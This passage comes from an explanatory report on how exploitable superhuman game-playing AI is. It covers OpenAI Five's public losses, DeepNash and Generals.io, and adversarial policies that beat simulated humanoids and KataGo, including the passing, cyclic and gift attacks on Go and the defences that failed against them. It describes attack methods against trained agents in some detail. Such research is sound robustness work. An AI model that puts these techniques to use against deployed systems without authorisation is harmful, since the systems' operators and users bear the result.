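The restricted choice of heroes may have mattered more. OpenAI had predicted the agent's chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible pairings of teams from the 17 heroes, and a program used these predictions to choose OpenAI Five's heroes. After OG's first choice in the first game, OpenAI Five's predicted chance of winning rose from 52.8 to 65.1 per cent. The prediction came from self-play and may not have been accurate against people, but OG had no comparable experience with such a small pool.

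Berner and colleagues recognised that beating one champion team did not show that OpenAI Five could handle everything human players might try. OpenAI Five Arena, a public event held from 18 to 21 April, tested whether it could. OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42. Its 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some before play began. Excluding those, it won 99.0 per cent of 4,117 games. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human victory came in game 459, more than six hours after the event opened.

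Players shared ideas for beating OpenAI Five on Reddit and Discord. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how one team won ten games in a row. Its players spread out across the lanes, attacked buildings and avoided group fights. They killed enemy creeps before they reached the team's base, which kept a protective effect on its buildings active. They also used invisibility to escape and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient, so the team could destroy it quickly once it was exposed.

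Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) adds that three other teams each won three games in a row. Reports disagree about how many teams won. Berner and colleagues count 29, but if one team won ten games and three won three each, the other 25 would share only 23 wins, less than one per team. The gaming site Player.One gives 22, which fits the other figures.

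### How repeatable were the weaknesses?

Ten wins in a row are hard to explain by luck, since even a team with a 50% chance in each game would win ten straight only about once in a thousand attempts, and most teams' chances were much lower. The winning method also resembles the early weakness that Berner and colleagues describe, because it denied OpenAI Five the group fights it relied on. Few opponents in self-play would have avoided those fights so persistently, because they were all versions of the same agent.

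However, splitting up to attack buildings is an ordinary tactic, and the team may just have been very good. GamesBeat reports that only 115 players beat OpenAI Five, with an average rating of 6,500, far above a typical player's. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that no one had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. He acknowledged that the hand-written parts were a weakness that more training would not fix, but said the agent could still learn to deal with invisibility.

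Both bots therefore provide evidence that a policy can win nearly every game and still have repeatable weaknesses. The evidence from 2017 is stronger, because players found several methods and creep pulling didn't require beating the bot at what it did well. For OpenAI Five, the main evidence is one team's ten-game streak, which made up 0.14 per cent of all games. Even a completely reliable attack could barely affect the overall win rate if only one team used it.

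A later experiment showed that OpenAI Five had much more room for improvement than public play had revealed. OpenAI trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game, using the same general method. After two months, Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98 per cent of games. Measured as an opponent's win rate minus ½, OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore 0.48 or more, out of a maximum of 0.5. Rerun was a stronger player overall, and OpenAI had not trained it to target OpenAI Five's blind spots. Berner and colleagues don't report training an agent to target them, or training a version of OpenAI Five with exploiters, so the experiment cannot show how much a league would have helped.

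### Stratego and the search for equilibrium

In Stratego, a board game about capturing the opponent's flag, each player arranges 40 pieces of different strengths. Players can see where the enemy pieces are but not what they are, so a predictable player is easy to exploit. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, an agent trained without human games, exploiters or a search through possible moves. It used regularised Nash dynamics, the method later used for the Liar's Poker agent Solly.

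When a player with policy π chooses action a, and the opponent with policy π′ chooses action a′, this method changes the player's reward to

r − η log(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(a′) / π′_ref(a′)),

where r is the ordinary reward, π_ref and π′_ref are the players' reference policies, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than its reference policy does, and gains when the opponent does the same.

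Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. Suppose both start by choosing heads 99.9 per cent of the time, and η is 0.2. The first stage settles with the matching player choosing heads 89.6 per cent of the time and the other player 26.3 per cent. With a stake of 1, a best response now earns 0.79 against the matching player and 0.47 against the other, down from 0.998 against each. Each later stage uses the previous result as its reference and brings both players closer to equilibrium. Unlike in fictitious play, the latest policy itself converges.

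This guarantee applies to an idealised version of the process, which DeepNash's neural network can only approximate. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform, and reached third place in both the yearly and all-time rankings. It also won over 97 per cent of its games against existing Stratego programs, none of which it had trained against.

Perolat and colleagues call DeepNash robust against opponents that try to exploit it, but they tested it against people and existing programs, not an attacker trained to beat it. They note that estimating a best response during training is computationally intractable in Stratego. Even so, an attacker weaker than a best response could have provided a lower bound on DeepNash's exploitability once it was trained. Fifty games are also few for finding a rare weakness, since the public needed 459 games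 to beat OpenAI Five once.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* reports that a successor by Sokota and colleagues reached superhuman play in 2026. Sokota and colleagues also trained a single policy, using magnetic mirror descent, a regularised form of self-play that discourages large changes from the previous version. Superhuman play is again a measure of strength, so the result doesn't show how exploitable the policy is.

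### Training only against the current self

The Generals.io agent used an even simpler method. It always trained against its current version, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Because a random policy would almost never find a distant enemy base, training began with the bases two to six steps apart, and the distance increased as the agent improved. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

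The deployed agent, however, used a running average of the parameters from roughly the last thousand rounds of training, rather than the latest version's parameters. The paper suggests that averaging preserves responses to opponents that the latest version no longer meets, which is also a reason to train against past versions. From round 4,000 onwards, the averaged agent led the latest version by a mean of 65 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 59 per cent of games.

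In two months of public play, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games. The evaluation did not include a trained attacker, but two of the best human players met the same fixed policy many times. One, Mithraaaa, won 65 of 249 games during those two months and two of seven afterwards. The other, shimatetsu, won 17 of 42 and then one of eight. Neither player appears to have found a reliable attack, although the later games are few. These were also ordinary ranked games, and unlike in Tencent's evaluation of ROA-Star, no one had asked the players to look for weaknesses.

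The Generals.io agent's success shows that a league is not always necessary for superhuman strength. But its designers chose the game partly because it is much simpler than StarCraft II, where exploiters made AlphaStar's main agent stronger.

A 2026 study by Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability more directly, using standard benchmark games. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* explains that researchers had long assumed methods based on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose reinforcement learning in games with hidden information. The study found that well-tuned general-purpose methods with a simple regulariser matched or beat PSRO and a neural form of fictitious play. Growing a population of opponents was therefore not necessary for low exploitability in those games, but the published win rates for Stratego and Generals.io don't show whether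 one is necessary there.

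## Can a superhuman player still lose to a cheap exploit?

Yes, a superhuman player can still lose to an exploit. KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays better than any human, lost 97 per cent of its games against an adversary that a beginner can beat. An adversary, or adversarial policy, is trained to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. OpenAI Five, DeepNash and the Generals.io agent never faced one in their published tests. KataGo has faced several, and after its developer trained it to resist the known attacks, researchers found new ones.

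### Winning by falling over

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked the simulated humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner has to cross a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The runner had trained for at least 680 million steps against old versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They could observe the runner's actions but not its network's weights, and they rewarded the blocker only at the end of each game.

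The new blocker never learned to stand up. It dropped to the ground and lay in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. This adversary won 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for the ordinary blocker.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's movements by showing the runner a constant, typical starting position for the blocker. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, losing 78 per cent of games, but it won 99 per cent against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Unusual behaviour alone was not enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games.

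The attack was weaker where the adversary had less freedom. In sumo, a humanoid that falls loses immediately, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents against two other victims. It also did poorly against the four-legged "ants", whose simpler bodies give a victim fewer numbers to observe.

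Further training helped the runner only against the adversary it had trained against, whose win rate fell from 87 to about 10 per cent. A runner trained only against that adversary lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker, but one trained against both kept most of its skill. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the improved runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. They also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, so the defence had at least forced them to make contact.

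These humanoids were clumsy by human standards, so their weakness might have come from poor overall skill. KataGo was a much harder test.

### How to attack a Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

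KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Before choosing a move, the program usually also searches through possible continuations, and each position it examines counts as one visit. The search repeatedly follows the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + α × P(c) × √N / (1 + n),

where V(c) is the average estimate of winning in the positions examined after that move, P(c) is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of positions examined so far, n is the number examined after c, and α is a constant. The second term directs the search to moves that the network favours but the search has neglected. A move with a probability of 50 per cent starts with 500 times the bonus of a move with 0.1 per cent, so a move that the network wrongly dismisses may get little attention.

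In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked the strongest KataGo network available at the time of their main experiments. They estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than 128 visits per move. The network stayed fixed while the adversary trained and played against it. The adversary could run the network on any position to see which moves it rated highest, but had no access to its weights. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

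The researchers trained the adversary with KataGo's own method, but made two changes. First, the adversary learned from games against the victim, not against itself as KataGo does, and only from its own moves in those games. Second, its search used the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, as in Timbers and colleagues' method, so it could plan for blunders that a sensible player would never make.

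This prediction left out the victim's search. A more faithful version ran that search in full at each of the victim's turns, but against a victim with 4,096 visits, this would make the adversary's own search take about 4,096 times as much compute. Wang and colleagues used the version without the victim's search for most of their results.

Because the adversary started from a random network, Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Each time the adversary won more than half its games, they moved it to a later version, and they eventually gave KataGo more and more search.

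### The passing trick

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. The adversary took a corner of the board and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

Human players would agree that the scattered stones were hopeless and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these games removed such stones only where the surrounding group could survive even if its owner never moved again. Elsewhere, a single enemy stone stopped an area from counting as territory. KataGo could have captured the stones before passing, but its network predicted that it would win without doing so. After KataGo's last move, the predicted winning margin was 135 points on average, but KataGo lost by 86 one move later.

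KataGo had trained under these rules, received them as an input, and had its optional features for human-style scoring switched off. This counts against the objection that the loss was a dispute over scoring rather than a failure at Go. The exploit was still shallow, because it stopped working once KataGo searched at least 32 positions per move, and a hand-written rule against passing too early made the adversary lose every game. Finding it took only 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

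### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack against KataGo with the passing rule in place, and the new adversary found a deeper flaw. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, most simply by capturing the small group inside, but it does not take them. When the adversary fills the last point, it captures the ring and usually wins the game.

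KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often changed only one move before KataGo lost its ring of stones.

The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits per move. Removing the passing rule made little difference: the adversary won 97.3 per cent of games. It won 82 per cent at one million visits and 72 per cent at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be from about 58 to 84 per cent. A search of that size takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

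Training this adversary took a lot of computation, equivalent to about six years on one V100 graphics processor, but that was only 14 per cent of what Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation, won 94 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

### Beaten by a beginner, copied by an expert

The two adversaries that beat KataGo play poorly against humans. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, played both to check that they weren't simply better at the game than KataGo, and won. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games in a month on KGS, a public Go server, and ranked at about the level of a beginner. It may have been at some disadvantage there, because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's.

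The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. These results form a cycle near the top of the game, where the spinning-top hypothesis predicts few cycles, which makes the attack a clear opponent exploit.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest available on the KGS Go server and had no connection with the team. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat any opponent. Other players have since used the method against several strong programs.

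A person can use the attack in new games, which shows that the flaw is a general misunderstanding. This would not be possible if the attack depended on one precise pattern of stones that confused the network. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited this weakness before, although enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019. A learning program found it, and a person then learned to exploit it from only a few of the program's games.

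### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own. For each, they trained new adversaries against the defended program, usually starting from an earlier adversary.

**Training on attack positions.** To defend against cyclic attacks, KataGo's training included self-play games that started with such an attack under way. These made up 0.08 per cent of games at first and later a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary stopped winning, but further training against the defended program raised the adversary's win rate from 0 to 92 per cent. This training used 8 per cent as much computation as the defence, and the refined attack differed only slightly from the old one.

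A separate adversary exploited a different weakness with what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then needed to capture one back, but this rule made the recapture illegal, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survived. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

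In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen to zero and the cyclic attack's from 65 to 3 per cent. But another adversary that built larger rings won 75 per cent of games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training the original KataGo network to resist an adversary and training the adversary to beat it again. During each defence, the network played 18 per cent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It soon won over 95 per cent of games against that adversary and also beat all the earlier ones. After nine rounds, the final adversary still won 59 per cent of games against the network at 4,096 visits.

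The more telling test used an adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds. It won 81 per cent of games against the defended network at 512 visits, though it was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train that network. *Iterated adversarial training*, the team's page on this defence, describes how the adversary led the network to form pairs of stones that are normally efficient and strongly connected, but that later became part of a vulnerable ring.

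At 4,096 visits, the same adversary won only 4 per cent of games, and more training brought no improvement. By contrast, the adversary trained against the original KataGo quickly learned to win at high search once it could win at low search. The defence therefore made deep-search attacks considerably harder, although the final adversary from the nine rounds shows that they were still possible. The defence also seems to have weakened ordinary play somewhat, since the original network won 66 per cent of games against the defended one.

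KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. According to *Vision transformer*, another of the team's pages, the other strong programs known to lose to cyclic attacks, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Tencent's FineArt, also use convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

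The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, beat this program in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. This attack took a lot of computation by the standards of the others. Including the original adversary's training, it used more than four times as much as the victim's training, which was brief. The additional training alone used less than the victim's.

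The table gives the main results. Each adversary's computation includes that used to train any earlier adversary it started from. Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of the computation used to train KataGo, which lowers the original attack's share of that figure to 10 per cent.

| Victim | Attack | Computation, as share of victim's | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
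| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 10% | 4,096 / 10 million | 97% / 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Refined cyclic | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Refined cyclic | 13% | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger rings | 9% | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary | 26% | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% |
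| After nine rounds | New adversary | 5% | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% |
| Vision transformer | Refined cyclic | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours the attacker, even though training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences over the nine rounds. Stopping a known attack takes little computation, but the defender has to anticipate every new attack, because missing one is enough to lose.

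### Why the weakness persists

One possible explanation is self-play. KataGo trains against copies of itself, as OpenAI Five did, so its opponent has the same blind spots and neither side is likely to attack a ring that both wrongly evaluate as safe. This fits the range of programs affected, most of which learned by similar methods, and the transformer's failure.

A shortage of examples cannot fully explain the failure, because the nine-round defence supplied a great many. The network learned to handle the rings it was trained on but failed on rings with a different shape inside. These differences hardly matter to a human player, because the answer is always to capture the inner group. The network evidently learned something narrower than that principle.

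Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local way of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for larger groups. The transformer also lost, which is evidence that the weakness isn't specific to convolutional networks, although Tseng and colleagues tested only one transformer of modest depth. They also cite work by Wu and colleagues in which a hybrid of the two designs was less vulnerable to cyclic positions than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

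Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on a ring of stones with its activity on an almost identical position in which one changed stone broke the ring. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th. Training on attack positions had changed the same channels, so this defence seems to have adjusted a specific part of how the network evaluates positions.

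In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, a commenter proposed that the attacks push the disaster too many moves ahead for the network to detect, and that the search then neglects the moves that would reveal it. Wu replied that the new attacks on the nine-round network and the transformer were still attacks on rings. Both may be right, since the network could misjudge the ring and extra computation could fail to correct the error because the search neglects those moves.

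Experiments with search support this combination. An expert selected ten lost games and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. At 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions, and at 500,000 it chose a winning move in eight. But adversaries trained against deeper search set traps that took more moves to play out. The decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 for an earlier adversary. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

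Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or using methods such as PSRO and DeepNash that aim for an equilibrium. These methods have not been tested against the cyclic attack. Finding attacks with less compute would also help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for varied game situations in which a policy fails, without training an adversary.

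### Practising on a fixed victim

The cyclic adversary played about a million training games against victims that never adapted to it. A real opponent might allow only a few games, keep its program secret, or change it after a loss. On this view, the experiments show what an attacker can do with a copy of the victim, but provide little evidence about attackers that haven't trained against their opponent.

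Gleave and colleagues reply that a fixed victim is realistic. Engineers usually test a safety-critical system and then freeze it, because further learning could introduce new faults. The attacker still needs access to that system or a similar one, such as a public release or, in war, a captured weapon.

An attack learned against one program can also work against another that the attacker has never practised on. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1 per cent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary's search also still predicted KataGo's replies, and the new opponents often replied differently. Pelrine adapted better and beat Leela Zero when it was running at 100,000 visits per move.

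This worked because the programs shared a flaw, probably from similar training. More specialised attacks may not work even on other versions of the same program. As the passing adversary trained against the latest KataGo network, its win rate against an older one fell to around 22 per cent. Changing the victim regularly could therefore defeat some attacks. It would not reliably stop cyclic ones, since the final adversary from the nine rounds also beat every earlier version of its victim.

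### KataGo since 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo has continued to improve since then. Its training log lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, the second much larger than the one they attacked, and a May 2026 release added experimental support for training transformers.

Nobody appears to have published a test of these newer networks against newly trained adversaries. The networks may be harder to exploit because they are larger and KataGo's training already included attack positions. Their ratings don't show whether they are, because the ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, where the original weakness never appeared. As of late 2026, the evidence indicates that KataGo was exploitable in 2024, but its current robustness is unknown.

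In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). In the deciding game, he had a two-stone advantage and five hours, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. The game was a calm contest over territory and showed no sign of a cyclic attack. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to beat KataGo by good play, whereas Pelrine, using the exploit against an older version, could give KataGo nine extra stones and still win.

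### Taking away the victim's moves

Another kind of attack restricts what the victim can do. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained a program to remove some of a player's legal actions before the player chose. In poker, for example, the attacker might make it impossible to raise. The player always had at least one action left and did not know about the interference.

Most of the experiments used Leduc poker, a two-round game with six cards, and larger versions with up to 40. In the largest, the victim could face 5,531 different situations. It lost 0.09 units per hand without interference, 0.63 when actions disappeared at random, and 3.00 when the attacker chose which actions to remove. The loss was therefore 4.8 times as large under the attacker's choices as under random removal, compared with 2.2 times in the six-card game.

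Kujur estimates the damage from forcing an action in situation h as

ρ(h) × [Q(h, best action) − Q(h, forced action)],

where ρ(h) is the probability of reaching that situation and Q is the expected payoff. Forcing a mistake that costs 2 units in a situation that arises in 10 per cent of hands therefore costs about 0.2 units per hand. A good attacker targets decisions that are both common and important. When Kujur made random removal affect exactly as many situations as learned removal in the six-card game, the learned version still did more than twice as much damage.

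The same thing happened in a small pursuit game on a grid. Always removing the "up" action made no difference, because the fleeing player found another route, but removing whichever action mattered most at each position lowered the average score from 0.70 to −0.58. In a resource-collection game, the attacker did only 1.4 times as much damage as random removal.

Victims did not recover with further training under the same restrictions. This is less surprising than KataGo's failure to generalise, because a player without its best moves may have no good strategy left to learn. Even an equilibrium player, which no adversarial policy could exploit, can lose if some of its moves are removed. Kujur's attacker needs control over which actions are available, like a saboteur who can disable part of a machine. KataGo's adversary won with ordinary legal moves.

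## Can an observer read the intent behind a machine's unfamiliar strategy?

An observer can read intent from a machine's behaviour only if different goals lead to different behaviour and the observer knows which behaviour goes with which goal. People have learned a lot from unfamiliar machine play in Go and chess, but they already knew the machine was trying to win. An armed force watching a rival's autonomous aircraft may not know whether the aircraft is attacking or patrolling.

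An observer can know what a machine will do next, why its strategy works, or what goal the strategy serves without knowing the other two. A beginner at chess knows that a strong program's goal is to win but can't predict its moves. A guard who sees a drone turn at the same point every morning can predict the turn without knowing the reason for it. An officer may understand why a hilltop is a good site for a radar without knowing whether the radar's owner is planning an attack or expecting one.

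### Two strategies that looked like mistakes

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth row, where human tradition strongly discouraged playing so early. AlphaGo had learned from expert games before it trained by self-play, and Envisioning's *Move 37* reports that its network estimated a one in 10,000 chance, approximately, that a human would make this move. Professional commentators thought it was a mistake. DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move changed his mind.

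The commentators knew AlphaGo's goal but had neither predicted the move nor understood it. The one-in-10,000 figure measures how unusual the move was by human standards, not how good it was. Winning a game also doesn't prove that every strange move in it was sound. Hassabis (2016) wrote at the time, in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, that a move AlphaGo made early in the fifth game looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won that game too, but the win didn't settle whether the move was a mistake.

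AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers is also hard to judge. In StarCraft II, workers collect resources, which a player's base can spend on more workers (Irpan, 2019). Each base has a limited number of deposits, so beyond a certain point extra workers add little income. In its first matches against professionals, AlphaStar kept building workers past that point. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on a StarCraft community site, lists this among several decisions that looked questionable by professional standards. One reader commented that staffing a base properly is among the first things a player learns, while another wondered whether AlphaStar had made a discovery.

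DeepMind presents the extra workers as a way to strengthen the economy, but they may also have served as spares in case the opponent killed some. AlphaStar won all ten of those games, but it controlled its soldiers with inhuman precision and did not have to move a camera around the map, so it could have won even if the extra workers were wasteful. Researchers could test whether the extra workers helped by retraining the agent with a limit on workers and checking whether it won less often.

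### Working out a goal from an action

Intent inference means estimating an agent's goal from what it does. The standard method is Bayes' rule, which starts with a prior, the probability of each goal before the observation, and then asks how likely the observed action would be under each goal. Suppose an aircraft turns towards a border, and the only possibilities are an attack and a patrol. Then

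P(attack | turn) = P(turn | attack) × P(attack) / [P(turn | attack) × P(attack) + P(turn | patrol) × P(patrol)].

Suppose the prior probability of an attack is 10 per cent. An observer who knows how human pilots operate might expect a turn in 80 per cent of attacks and 20 per cent of patrols. Out of 100 flights, 10 would be attacks, 8 with a turn, and 90 would be patrols, 18 with a turn. Of the 26 flights that turn, 8 are attacks, so seeing a turn raises the observer's estimate from 10 to 31 per cent.

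Now suppose that a learned policy flies the aircraft, and that it turns in half of all flights whatever its mission. Then 5 attacks and 45 patrols include a turn, and 5 out of 50 is still 10 per cent. The observer should learn nothing from the turn. An observer who gives equal weight to these two descriptions of the aircraft would expect a turn in 65 per cent of attacks and 35 per cent of patrols:

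| What the observer assumes | Turns in attacks | Turns in patrols | Estimate after a turn | Estimate after no turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human doctrine | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Turns unrelated to the mission | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Either, with equal probability | 65% | 35% | 17% | 6% |

The last column shows that the wrong assumption can also make an observer too relaxed. If the aircraft flies straight, an observer relying on human doctrine would think an attack very unlikely, although the risk from this machine hasn't changed. The error also grows with repetition. An observer who treats three turns as three separate pieces of evidence for human-style behaviour would raise the estimate from 10 to 88 per cent, when it should stay at 10.

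Better data would help, but an observer can usually collect it only in peacetime. Watching hundreds of patrols shows how often the machine turns on patrol, but not how often it turns during an attack, because no attack has happened. Peacetime data can still limit the estimated chance of an attack. If the machine turns in half its patrols, one turn could raise the estimate to at most 18 per cent, even if the machine turned in every attack. This limit holds only while the rival keeps the same software and doesn't change the patrols to mislead the observer.

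### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People can learn to predict and partly understand unfamiliar play if they get enough help. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to extract chess ideas from AlphaZero, which learned the game without human examples, and teach them to experts. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

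The method looks for a concept in the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for each position. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with a worse one. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's internal activity at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activity at the same step of the worse line. For a concept that the preferred plan promotes, the method finds a list of weights v, most of them zero, such that

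v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The inequality is reversed when the plan avoids a concept. Other positions that satisfy the same conditions then serve as examples of the concept.

Many concepts found this way were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the example positions. They trained it on some examples and tested it on others. It improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the benefit did not come simply from copying a stronger player. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than patterns from human games could, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

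Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in an experiment. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations but no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
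|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined accuracy rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn advance, and planned to retreat to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour, which looks like a wasted move, weakened the opponent's king by drawing the pawn forward. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without that weakness.

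The experiment shows most directly that the grandmasters became better at predicting AlphaZero. Their comments suggest that they also understood some of the plans, since they described moves as clever but "not natural". But only four players took part, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned to look for strange moves in general rather than learning the particular concepts, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped separate these explanations, as random positions did in the test on the earlier version of AlphaZero.

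Human ideas explain part of what such programs learn. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games. But Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that another chess network, of grandmaster strength, matched human concepts less closely in its deeper layers. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers.

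The grandmasters learned under unusually good conditions, because the researchers had AlphaZero's network and could run its search on any position. An observer of a rival's weapon can normally see only its behaviour. That can be enough to learn a tactic. Pelrine copied the cyclic attack on KataGo from a few games, but like the grandmasters, he knew what the program was trying to achieve.

### Machines that model their opponents

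Opponent modelling means using an opponent's observed behaviour to estimate its strategy or its hidden situation. ROA-Star, Tencent's StarCraft II agent, does this during a game. Its network compresses the visible enemy units and buildings into a short numerical summary. In training, a second part of the network used the summary to predict what was out of sight, including the number of each kind of unit, the technologies under research and the location of important buildings.

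Huang and colleagues also rewarded ROA-Star for scouting that made these predictions better. The prediction error is

H(t) = −Σ log Pᵢ(t),

where Pᵢ(t) is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer to question i at time t. Every 30 seconds, the agent earned a reward equal to the largest fall in this error over that period. If a scout's discovery raises the probability of one correct answer from 0.25 to 0.5, for example, the error falls from 1.39 to 0.69, and the agent earns 0.69. An increase in the error brought no penalty, because prediction naturally gets harder as a game goes on.

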